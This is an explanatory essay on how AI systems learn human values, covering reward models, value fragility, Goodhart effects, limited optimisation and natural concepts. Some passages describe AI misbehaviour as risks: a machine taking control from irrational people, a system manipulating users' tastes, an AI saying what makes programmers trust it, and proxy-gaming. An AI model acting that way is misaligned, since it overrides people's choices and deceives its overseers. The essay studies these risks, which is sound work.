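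It may also help to look at how someone reaches a decision. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game with Bob, who is betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Her action is the same either way, but if we could read her reasoning as a computer program, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. We would still have to know that the part of the program labelled "cards" really represents cards, and a brain has no such labels.

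Machines may therefore still be able to learn what people want, but the theorem shows that designers have to give them normative assumptions as well as data, and that observing more behaviour won't correct poor assumptions.

### Learning from comparisons

Companies that train chatbots make such an assumption when they ask people, known as annotators, to choose between two responses to the same prompt. A reward model, which is an AI system that gives each response a score, learns from these choices. The company then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry rule. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

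P(annotator chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If responses A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If annotators chose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting score for A is about 1 above B's.

This again assumes noisy rationality, because it treats choices as reflecting a fixed scale of quality, with random errors. It can't represent a group of annotators who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also can't distinguish one annotator who wavers from a hundred who have firm but opposite tastes. A's score is 1 higher than B's whether each annotator has a 73% chance of choosing A or 73 annotators always choose A and 27 always choose B. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a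 survey of these methods, researchers can't identify the types of annotator from comparisons of two responses and would need rankings of three or more.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators' preferences diverged in about 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in another. In the samples they read, over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. For example, annotators were split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer about whether gold or silver makes a better gift. These are differences in taste, so averaging won't remove them as it would remove errors. Yet the reward models favoured one response about as strongly in these cases as when the annotators agreed, even after training on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a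 model that predicts a range of scores for each response.

Bradley–Terry scores also lose information about how much people care. Suppose 60 people out of 100 each score A higher than B by 2, and the other 40 score B higher than A by 10. If scores can be compared between people, B's average score is 2.8 higher. But the 60 choose A 88% of the time and the 40 almost never do, so A is chosen in about 53% of all comparisons. A single reward model fitted to these choices scores A slightly higher.

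Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe such a model as fitting a "mythical user" who stands in for everyone. They calculate how much average utility people can lose as a result. Suppose each person makes only one comparison and would choose their best option over their worst about 99% of the time. Then for every training method, there is some population in which the best result has at least 2.5 times the average utility that the method achieves. Standard methods can do much worse, especially when they have to keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour. These are worst cases and depend on adding up utilities across people, but they show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind isn't always enough.

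The choice of annotators also matters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowdworkers on 2,885 pairs of responses where each group was unanimous, and the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups' choices ranked the six chatbots that wrote the responses in the same order, so groups can agree on a ranking while disagreeing about individual responses. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the answers that 60 demographic groups gave to American opinion surveys. Some models matched people better than others overall, but the models tended to match the same groups best. Describing a group in the prompt didn't reliably move a model towards that group's views.

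Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built from, which has already learned from huge amounts of text, rather than from annotators. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same human preferences. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The language models already differed in this way before any preference training. The difference remained when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, and they describe it as surprisingly durable. One-word answers are an artificial test, but annotators' choices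 leave much of what a reward model favours undetermined, and the original language model helps determine the rest.

### Building the function deliberately

In 2019 Armstrong proposed a plan for constructing a person's utility function, since nobody can infer one from her behaviour. He starts from the normative assumption that preferences are found in people's mental models. When someone thinks "I don't want to go down that alley, in case I get mugged", she is comparing two situations that differ in one respect and ignoring everything else. Armstrong calls this comparison a partial preference. Each one has a weight for how strongly she holds it.

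Most people have only a few such thoughts in mind at any moment, so the machine also has to find out what they would think if someone asked. This is risky because people often construct preferences in response to a question. Armstrong therefore allows only short hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. He thinks long enough arguments can persuade people to endorse almost anything.

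This separates his plan from coherent extrapolated volition, an earlier proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wants would then agree. This could remove preferences that rest on ignorance or prejudice. But someone has to specify which facts people learn, in what order, and which changes to their character count as improvements. Different choices could lead to different wants. Armstrong starts from people roughly as they are. His function would correct false beliefs, but a bigot's function would still include the bigotry unless the bigot wanted to change.

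After collecting the partial preferences, the machine sorts them into preferences about the world, preferences about what kind of person to be, and preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. Armstrong calls this last kind meta-preferences. The machine groups similar preferences, extends each group to cover all situations, puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up by weight. Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights. Suppose Priya's preference for a warm bed has a weight of 3 and her preference for being fit has a weight of 2. If she also wishes she cared less about comfort, that meta-preference might halve the first weight to 1.5, and the function would then favour the run.

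Adding scores lets a large gain in one respect make up for a large loss in another, which may be wrong for preferences about identity. Suppose Priya wants to be a good runner and a good friend. One plan would leave her at 9 as a runner and 1 as a friend, while another would leave her at 4 for both. The first has the higher total, 10 against 8. Armstrong suggests combining such preferences with a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest score. One formula for this is −ln(e^(−a) + e^(−b)), where a and b are the two scores. It gives about 1 for the first plan and 3.3 for the second, so the second ranks higher. The result depends on where each scale starts, so somebody also has to decide what counts as zero.

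Armstrong knows that people's preferences don't form a utility function. He wants to build one because he expects it to remain stable if people or machines start modifying themselves, whereas other preferences might drift. He also accepts that his choices about weights and formulas are partly arbitrary and that other choices would produce a different function. He hopes any reasonable version would avoid disaster, because it would be built partly from the person's strong preferences against disaster.

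Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, objected to the step where the machine extends partial preferences to all situations. He values positive conscious experiences, but he doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. A machine would need a way to tell in order to apply his preference everywhere, and Dai doubted that standard machine learning could solve such a hard philosophical problem. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, but replied that the problem belongs to an earlier step, determining what the concepts in a person's head refer to.

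This reply only moves the difficulty to the earlier step. Armstrong's method for that step relies on associations between concepts in ordinary experience, and he admits that these break down in strange cases, such as whether a conscious plant would still be a plant in the sense we understand. He proposes giving less weight to preferences about such cases. That seems prudent for conscious plants, but the question of whether a computer program can have experiences is just as unfamiliar and might matter enormously.

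*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* makes a related objection using a more ordinary concept, health. Someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to replace her organs with machinery, while someone who wants to keep her body as it is would be horrified. With today's medicine, the two usually want the same things, so their behaviour gives little sign of which concept they are using. A reader suggests in the comments that the machine could look for cases where the possible interpretations conflict and ask people about those. The post's author replies that people give unprincipled and contradictory answers about situations far from their experience. The post also argues that Armstrong's plan has too many parts designed by hand, and that it would often be disastrous for a machine to follow people's opinions about how to combine their preferences.

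### Preferences that change

Armstrong's function describes a person's preferences at about one moment. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that these preferences change. People want different things when they are hungry, and their priorities shift as they age. After a hard choice, they often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less. Recommendation systems also change what people want, and can turn a casual listener into a devoted fan over a weekend.

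This makes it unclear which preferences a machine should satisfy. Suppose a music service can keep playing a listener the jazz she rates at 6 out of 10, or spend a month getting her used to a style that she now rates at 3 but will eventually rate at 9. Jazz wins 6 to 3 by her present tastes, but the new style wins 9 to 6 by the tastes she will have after the month. A service that always goes by present tastes will never introduce her to anything she would have to learn to like, while one that goes by future tastes has an incentive to change her tastes so that she is easy to please.

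Armstrong avoids part of this problem by having the machine measure preferences at a fixed time, so that it can't gain by changing them later. But many people want their values to develop, and he admits that his plan doesn't yet accommodate this well. He also expects people to reject a machine's account of their true preferences simply because it came from a machine. He suggests that if we were confident the function was safe, we might want the machine to nudge people subtly towards accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered the nudging would trust the machine even less.

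Kanwal and Tran propose instead that designers regulate how a system influences preferences. Their standards include limits on manipulation and a requirement that people endorse, on reflection, any changes to their preferences. These standards would count against a service that makes its listeners easy to please. They are also normative assumptions, because a listener who has come to love the new style behaves the same way whether the service educated her taste or exploited a weakness.

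Armstrong and Mindermann describe advertising software that manipulates people into buying a product and then infers from the sales that they like it. A machine with a better model of people would detect the manipulation but might still have reason to take over. If it correctly values a run at 3 for Priya and a lie-in at only 1, it gets a better score by forcing her out of bed than by letting her turn off the alarm. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that served people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from anyone irrational. They point out that their formalism doesn't yet include self-determination, so a designer who wants Priya to be free to stay in bed would have to add it.

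## Why is a nearly correct utility function not good enough?

The machine that forces Priya out of bed has all of her utility function except her wish to decide for herself. The harm from leaving something out depends on how much the machine gains by sacrificing it, and on how far the machine goes in pursuing everything else.

### The complexity of value

In 1973 the philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes his list as one of the most comprehensive. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, justice, achievement, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation, and ends with "etc." An entry on the forum LessWrong calls the "etc." the tricky part, because many other values may belong on the list.

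Yudkowsky's 2016 GreaterWrong entry, *Complexity of value*, tests claims that a few values explain the rest, such as the claim that people value freedom only because it makes them happy. The test is whether a more powerful machine would find a better means to the same end. A machine that can make only small changes might give people more freedom in order to make them happier. A machine without that limit would get more happiness by keeping brains in constant bliss, with no freedom at all. Anyone who objects to this outcome values something besides happiness.

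Yudkowsky argues that no short program could describe what a machine should bring about, if the machine has to work from that program without learning more from people. He imagines someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The person explaining objects that friendships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each answer adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

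One of his arguments is that most long strings of symbols have no shorter description, because there are far more long strings than short ones. But this applies to strings picked at random. The digits of pi look random, yet a short program can print them, so the argument doesn't rule out a short description of human values. Evolution may be a better reason to doubt that one exists. According to a hypothesis in the LessWrong entry, natural selection gave people separate drives that helped their ancestors reproduce, and these drives still operate whether or not they help with reproduction now. If so, we have no reason to expect them to reduce to a single principle.

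*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can specify a complete utility function, because no computer could evaluate every possible situation. This objection applies to a function that lists every outcome, but a formula avoids it. If Yudkowsky is right, though, the correct formula is long, and a designer who writes one by hand will probably leave something out.

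### Losing one value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that leaving out a single value could make the future worthless. A powerful machine with nearly all human values but no dislike of monotony might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A machine that knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real, might make people feel they had helped a friend when they had helped no one. Yudkowsky later compared human values to a 1,000-byte specification and suggested that a machine with 950 of those bytes might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it.

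Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent machine would not necessarily get bored. If it maximised expected utility, it would explore only enough to find a good option and then repeat it, unless it valued novelty for its own sake. Human boredom is also hard to copy exactly, because it must not apply to some repeated activities, such as breathing, which is the example *In Praise of Boredom* gives.

These examples all remove something large. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) cites the researcher Katja Grace's objection that such examples are very specific ways of being slightly wrong. A function that weights each value a few per cent too high or too low is also nearly correct, and it may do much less damage.

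Carlsmith adds that the argument might apply to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with life in a simulation. If any small difference in values were enough to ruin the future, most people's ideal worlds would be worthless to other people, and he doubts that they are. The closest he has found to a general argument is that two functions can match on the options people usually consider but differ on the far larger set that a powerful machine could search. The option that scores highest on the wrong function might then be no better than a random one. He thinks someone still needs to explain when and why the functions diverge.

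### Dividing 100 units

A simple example shows part of the reason. Suppose a town has 100 units of money to divide between roads (x) and water (y), and the true value of a division is √x + √y, so each extra unit spent on either does less good than the one before. The best plan is an even split, which scores 14.1. A system whose utility function counts only roads will spend all 100 units on them and score 10.

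The last column of the table uses natural logarithms instead of square roots. Logarithms may suit water better because they fall without limit as the amount approaches zero, and a town can't survive without any water.

| Roads (x) | Water (y) | √x + √y | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 30 | 70 | 13.8 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
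| 100 | 0 | 10 | No lower limit |

If the town starts with 10 units for roads, the system helps at first. Anyone judging it by its early results would conclude that it had the right goal. It starts doing harm after the even split, and once roads get more than 90 units, the town is worse off than when it started.

With logarithms, the true value falls fastest as water runs out. Cutting water from 1 unit to 0.01 lets the system spend 1% more on roads, but it lowers the true value by 4.6. Each further hundredfold cut lowers it by about another 4.6 and adds almost nothing to roads. If the true value were x + y, the omission would do no harm, because a unit of roads would make up for a unit of water however little water was left.

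### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about objectives that omit something a person values. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing together indefinitely. She gives a robot a proxy, a quantity to optimise in place of what she values, which leaves out at least one attribute. The robot then keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

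According to the theorem, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes she includes and whatever method the robot uses. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns of the right kind satisfy this condition. The theorem also shows that unlimited harm is not guaranteed when the condition fails.

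Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a service that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. If the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure, it ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total utility of 14.1. Utility rises at first but then falls below its starting point, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes.

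The theorem assumes that the robot follows one fixed proxy to its limit and that omitted attributes can fall very far. In the town's square-root example, though, spending on water can't go below zero, so the loss stops when the score reaches 10. The model also leaves out cases where improving one attribute reliably improves another, because all its attributes compete for resources.

### Wrong weights and rare errors

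Later work has examined proxies that include every attribute. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) suggested studying proxies of this kind that are simpler than the true function, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea. The second paper considers states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the attributes have limits, then for any such state, some proxy values every attribute and still leads the system there. In one of the paper's examples, an AI managing a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

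The loss depends on how wrong the weights are. If the town's system overvalues roads threefold, maximising 3√x + √y, it gives roads 90 units and water 10, and the true value is 12.6 out of a possible 14.1. If it overvalues roads tenfold, the true value is still 10.9. These large errors cause fairly modest losses, which supports Grace's objection.

Other small errors cause large losses. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that earns a large reward for reaching a goal but needs a long time to reach it again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and takes 1,000 steps to reach, an average of 0.1 per step. If the designer also gives a reward of 5 for each step spent at a stage along the way, the system earns the most by staying at that stage forever.

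A function can also be right almost everywhere and disastrously wrong in one place. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI that controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. It agrees with people about three of them but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. For worlds that vary continuously, they prove that a function can give its highest score to the worst possible state even if its rate of disagreement with people is arbitrarily low. Their proof adds a narrow spike to the true function at that state and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere. The proof doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a function, and Cross and colleagues admit that their construction isn't very natural.

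How likely harm is depends partly on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" by treating a measured score as the true value plus an independent error. If the true value and the error both follow a bell curve, choosing options with higher scores keeps helping, though less and less. If huge errors are more common than huge true values, the very highest scores come mostly from error, and choosing more selectively makes the result worse. As a rough guide for such cases, a score that has a correlation of 0.99 with true value is safe for picking the top 14% of options, but not a smaller group. To pick the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be about 0.99995. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign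 Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the true value and still found a case where selecting too hard does harm.

### Learning the function instead

Complexity makes a utility function hard to write by hand, but a machine might learn a long one from data. Yudkowsky compares coding a definition of worthwhile happiness to coding a rule that recognises pictures of cats, which he calls impossible. Neural networks do recognise cats, using millions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. So even if human values have no short description, a person may not need to write the function. But a learned function can also be slightly wrong, so the argument about fragility still applies. The designer also still has to supply normative assumptions.

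Language models strengthen this reply, which denies that a nearly correct function would probably lack a whole value. They already judge ordinary cases well, and a model trained on vast amounts of human writing is unlikely to have missed that people dislike monotony. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that gives good moral answers may only have learned to say what makes its programmers trust it. Even a model that answers honestly may misjudge unusual cases, and a system that searches for the highest possible score is likely to reach them.

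### Weaker optimisation and regular correction

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a chatbot with three possible responses to a prompt. The reward model ranks the two common responses correctly but overrates the rare one.

| Response | How often the chatbot writes it | True acceptability | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
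| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before any optimisation, the chatbot's responses have an average acceptability of 0.74. If it always writes the response with the highest reward, it writes C, the worst of the three. If it instead drafts five responses and sends the one with the highest reward, C is seldom among the drafts, and the average rises to 0.84. With 100 drafts, C is among them 87% of the time, and the average falls to 0.47.

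Designers who limit optimisation think a machine need not maximise its utility function. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top-scoring fraction of the options. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016. A quantilizer that used the top 10% of the chatbot's usual responses would write A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time, for an average of 0.8.

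This works because the reward model's worst error concerns a rare response. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two faulty proxies in a similar example. Optimising the proxy that overrates rare, bad outputs raises true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before it falls. Optimising the one that overrates the most common output lowers true reward from the start, and even a method that strictly limits optimisation brings it down to 0.04. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a designer can guarantee a minimum true reward by keeping a system close to its original behaviour. But the guarantee may leave no room for improvement, for instance if improving would require something the system never did before.

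People could also correct the machine as it goes, so that it would not have to follow one fixed function. Suppose the town starts with 10 units for roads and 90 for water. An official tells the system to improve the roads, where money does more good at that point, and checks the result each time the system moves 15 units from water to roads. At the third check, roads have 55 units and water has 45, so the official sees that the system has gone slightly too far and stops it. The true value of this split is 14.1, compared with the 10 the system would have reached alone.

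Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular correction of this kind leads to steady improvement if the robot changes the world slowly enough between checks and doesn't waste resources. A robot that wastes resources could destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in its proxy, and the person could be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately. They also consider a robot that leaves every attribute omitted from its proxy unchanged. Any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain, but it is hard to build a robot that protects the many things nobody has told it about.

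*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares regular correction to renegotiating a contract. Parties who can't foresee everything sometimes sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate once they know more. This can work with a machine only if people can change its instructions and notice what is going wrong. The town's official can see how much money is left for water. The designers of the recommendation service would find it much harder to see that the community's well-being was falling, which is one reason they left well-being out of the proxy.

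## What does it mean to ground values in natural concepts?

Designers who leave community well-being out of a proxy can often still recognise a community that is doing badly. People notice that a neighbour is lonely, a boss is unfair or a child lacks basic necessities, usually without needing a definition. These judgements also shape their preferences. A tenant may prefer one landlord because the other treats people cruelly.

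If people form preferences by applying concepts such as fair, cruel and deprived, then an AI system should model those concepts and how people apply them, as well as the resulting choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction takes preferences as given, and its mathematics doesn't depend on how people formed them.

### The reasons behind a choice

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who put their careers ahead of their relationships. Some do it out of ambition and others because of social pressure, but their choices look the same.

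Suppose Maya and Daniel both work 70 hours a week at a law firm and have turned down 40-hour jobs with the local council. Maya cares about interesting work, Daniel cares about what his family thinks of him, and both care about seeing their friends. A legal aid clinic then offers each of them a job that is interesting but has long hours and would not impress their families.

| Job | Interest | Family's approval | Time with friends | Maya's total | Daniel's total |
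|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 8 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Council | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Clinic | 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

Maya scores each job by adding up interest and friends, while Daniel adds up approval and friends. They give the first two jobs the same scores, so a machine given only these scores would treat them as the same person. But if the law firm closed, Maya would go to the clinic and Daniel to the council. To predict this, the machine would need information about what each of them was looking for.

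A defender of utility functions could reply that the table contains two utility functions that take concepts as inputs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a reasonable first step, but have two reservations. First, adding the scores assumes people can always trade one value against another, which hard choices give us reason to doubt. Second, many concepts aren't features a machine can read off a situation. To judge whether an action was helpful, it has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. To judge whether a research paper is novel, it has to compare the paper with everything already known in the field. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' three-stage model of decisions therefore gives each concept its own procedure for evaluating the options.

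A machine could try to infer these procedures from people's decisions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that decisions may contain too little information. They suggest using language models, which learn from text how people use evaluative words, and building that knowledge into a more structured model of human reasoning.

### Thick concepts

Philosophers call concepts such as cruelty, fairness and generosity "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. "Thin" concepts, such as good and preferable, evaluate without describing much. If someone says a man was cruel, we learn roughly what he did as well as what the speaker thinks of it.

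R. M. Hare thought that we could separate a thick concept into a description that anyone could apply and an attitude towards whatever fits it. A machine could then learn the description and ignore the attitude. John McDowell argued in 1981 that this may be impossible, because someone who doesn't see the point of the evaluation might see nothing that the cases have in common. For example, the same joke can be friendly between equals and cruel to a lonely child, and people tell the difference by noticing what would be bad about it. On McDowell's view, an outsider who didn't understand this couldn't predict how people would apply the word "cruel" to new cases. But an outsider can understand an evaluation without agreeing with it, as when an atheist historian learns which remarks medieval Christians would have called blasphemous. If McDowell is right, a machine has to model the outlook behind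 a concept, but it doesn't have to share that outlook.

Edelman and colleagues want designers to use what they call thick models of value. These would separate values from addictions and passing fads, represent shared norms as well as individual goals, and record why people hold a value so that a machine can apply it in new situations. They think plain text, which AI companies often use to write principles for their chatbots, is also too thin. Suppose a chatbot is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could provide them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't determine which it should do, because it doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning and integrity.

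One proposed method uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what people would pay attention to when choosing a response, because asking for their preferences or principles would tend to produce slogans from both sides. People might mention whether the response is kind or supportive. A criterion counts as a value only if people use it to choose and it isn't merely a means to something else, so "acquiring wealth" would not count.

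Rules like this are normative assumptions. A designer might class Daniel's concern for his family's approval as social pressure and leave it out, while Daniel might say that honouring his parents is part of a good life. Edelman and colleagues accept that designers have to take a stance, but want it to concern the form of values rather than their content. This distinction is hard to maintain because a rule about form can still exclude something a person sincerely cares about. They acknowledge that their approach is "still mostly theoretical".

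### Concepts that evolved

People who call fairness a natural concept may mean that it belongs to human nature. The economist Ken Binmore defends a view like this in *Natural Justice* (2005). A group can usually share the benefits of cooperation in many stable ways, and it wastes a great deal if its members fight over which to adopt. Binmore argues that a sense of fairness evolved because it lets people agree on one of these ways peacefully. Like language, he suggests, fairness has a deep structure common to the species and details that vary between cultures.

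A related suggestion in AI alignment is to define human values as the preferences and moral intuitions that people evolved to have, and to let machines learn them using evolutionary psychology. This would give the machine a scientific question to investigate, though explanations of how a trait evolved are much easier to propose than to test. This definition also wouldn't produce a utility function. Evolved intuitions clearly rule out killing everyone, but they leave many options unranked and offer little guidance in situations unlike those our ancestors faced. Some evolved tendencies are also unwelcome, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders.

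In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) suggests that values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and that we feel good or bad about the concepts as a result. He cites an AI system that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. Its internal representation of Space Invaders grouped some screens that looked different but were about equally promising, and separated some that looked alike but differed in value. Human emotions may group events in a similar way. Losing a first love and losing a treasured possession have little in common physically, but both cause sadness because something valuable is gone. Sotala presents his definition as preliminary. If it is right, a creature that found different things rewarding would form different concepts.

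### Natural abstractions

A concept might also be natural because the structure of the world makes it useful to almost any learner. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, describes this idea in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, many different kinds of agent would form roughly the same abstractions, mostly the ones people use. He thinks an abstraction is mostly the information about one part of the world that still matters far away from it. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but you need only six numbers to describe its position and orientation.

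Wentworth's evidence includes how fast children learn words. A child can learn "apple" from one or two examples, although there are astronomically many ways to sort pictures into apples and everything else, so the child must already have some idea of which groupings are worth naming. He also points out that people care about trees and windows and not about fluctuations in quantum fields, so a theory of abstraction would greatly narrow the search for human values. This argument shows only that values are about natural abstractions, since "tree" could be a natural abstraction even if "beautiful tree" is not.

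Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be sure of finding its own concept in another agent's model of the world. Alice and Bob both observe two things, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them, but they may use different hidden variables to explain what they see. Each variable must account for everything that connects the two observations. If T is Alice's variable, this means that once she knows T, one observation tells her nothing more about the other:

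P(X₁, X₂ | T) = P(X₁ | T) × P(X₂ | T).

T is a natural latent if Alice can also work it out from either observation alone:

T = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature meets both conditions for two distant samples of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from either sample, and once we know it, studying the motion of the molecules in one sample doesn't help us predict their motion in the other. Bob's variable has to include all the information the two samples share. The temperature is part of that information, so anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out the temperature.

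Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice can be sure of recovering T only if each sample determines it, because Bob could use a complete description of either sample as his variable. Both results hold approximately when their conditions hold only approximately. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. Natural latents also don't always exist.

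Fairness may or may not meet these conditions, depending on what we observe. It fails if we observe the amount each person receives, because knowing that Ana received $5 doesn't tell us whether the division was fair unless we also know what Ben received. We could instead observe two bystanders who both look indignant whenever a division is unfair. If their reactions had nothing else in common, fairness would be a natural latent for those reactions. A learner could then discover that latent, but "whatever makes these people indignant" might describe it better than "fairness".

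Wentworth and Lorell think that humans and neural networks largely converge on similar concepts. They point out that different networks often develop similar representations, and that researchers have found what appear to be human concepts inside them. Wentworth accepts that some human concepts may not match natural boundaries. He says one sign of this would be people constantly confusing one another when they use the same word. This sometimes happens when people argue about whether a tax is fair.

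### Natural properties in ethics

In metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true, a natural property is one that the natural or social sciences could investigate. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that goodness is not a natural property. Suppose someone defines "good" as "pleasant". A person who knows that an experience is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good, but someone who knows that Tom is a bachelor can't sensibly ask whether he is unmarried. Moore thought the question of whether something is good would remain open whatever natural property was used to define "good".

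The philosopher Richard Boyd replied in 1988 that goodness might be a natural property even if this isn't true by definition. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it turned out to be. Boyd took goodness to be a bundle of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, together with whatever makes them support each other. On his account, the word "good" refers to this bundle because the bundle guides people's use of the word over time.

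Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a problem for this account in 1991. They imagined a planet called Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "right" to praise and to decide what to do, just as we do, but a different natural property guides their use of these words. Our use might depend on how much an action benefits people, and theirs on whether it respects certain duties. If Boyd were correct, we would be talking about different things, like two people who use "bank" to mean a river bank and a savings bank. Yet if we said that breaking a promise in order to help a stranger was right and they said it was wrong, we would seem to disagree.

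Some philosophers answer that this may be a disagreement about what to do, which is possible even if the words have different meanings. The example still matters for machines, because a machine could find out exactly which property guides people's use of "fair" without settling whether people ought to care about it.

### Why one kind of naturalness doesn't guarantee another

People everywhere like sweet things, but a learner without taste buds would use the concept of sweetness only to predict what people will eat. Temperature is useful to almost any learner, but people had no precise concept of it for most of their history, and it has no moral significance. The desire for revenge is widespread and may well have evolved, but that doesn't make revenge good. Binmore himself thinks that fairness evolved and that there are no moral truths for it to reflect. If Boyd is right about goodness, people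 may have to discover gradually what it consists of, and their evolved intuitions may be poor guides.

Evidence that a concept is natural in one sense therefore doesn't establish that it is natural in another. A machine might not develop a sense of fairness unprompted, even if psychologists found the same one in every society. Nor would finding a representation of fairness inside a neural network show that fairness should guide the network's decisions. Designers do need a concept that people share and machines can learn, but they probably don't need to settle the dispute between Moore and Boyd, because they could justify using the concept on the grounds that the people affected accept it.

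### The contingency objection

Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares argue in *Human Values Are Contingent* that kindness depends on accidents of human history. The essay is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict one another, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. On this account, people came to feel some of what they imagined others feeling, which is why we wince when someone drops a rock on their toe. An AI starts with no toes and no human brain to use as a model, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself.

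Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even intelligent aliens would usually be kind. Aliens as closely related as ants in a colony might not need a general sense of reciprocity. Others might have been good at mathematics before they formed large groups, and might cooperate by calculating how closely related they were. Accidents of culture also shape values. Yudkowsky and Soares think Christian belief in the equality of souls played an important part in ending most slavery, and they are not sure humanity would have reached the same conclusion without it.

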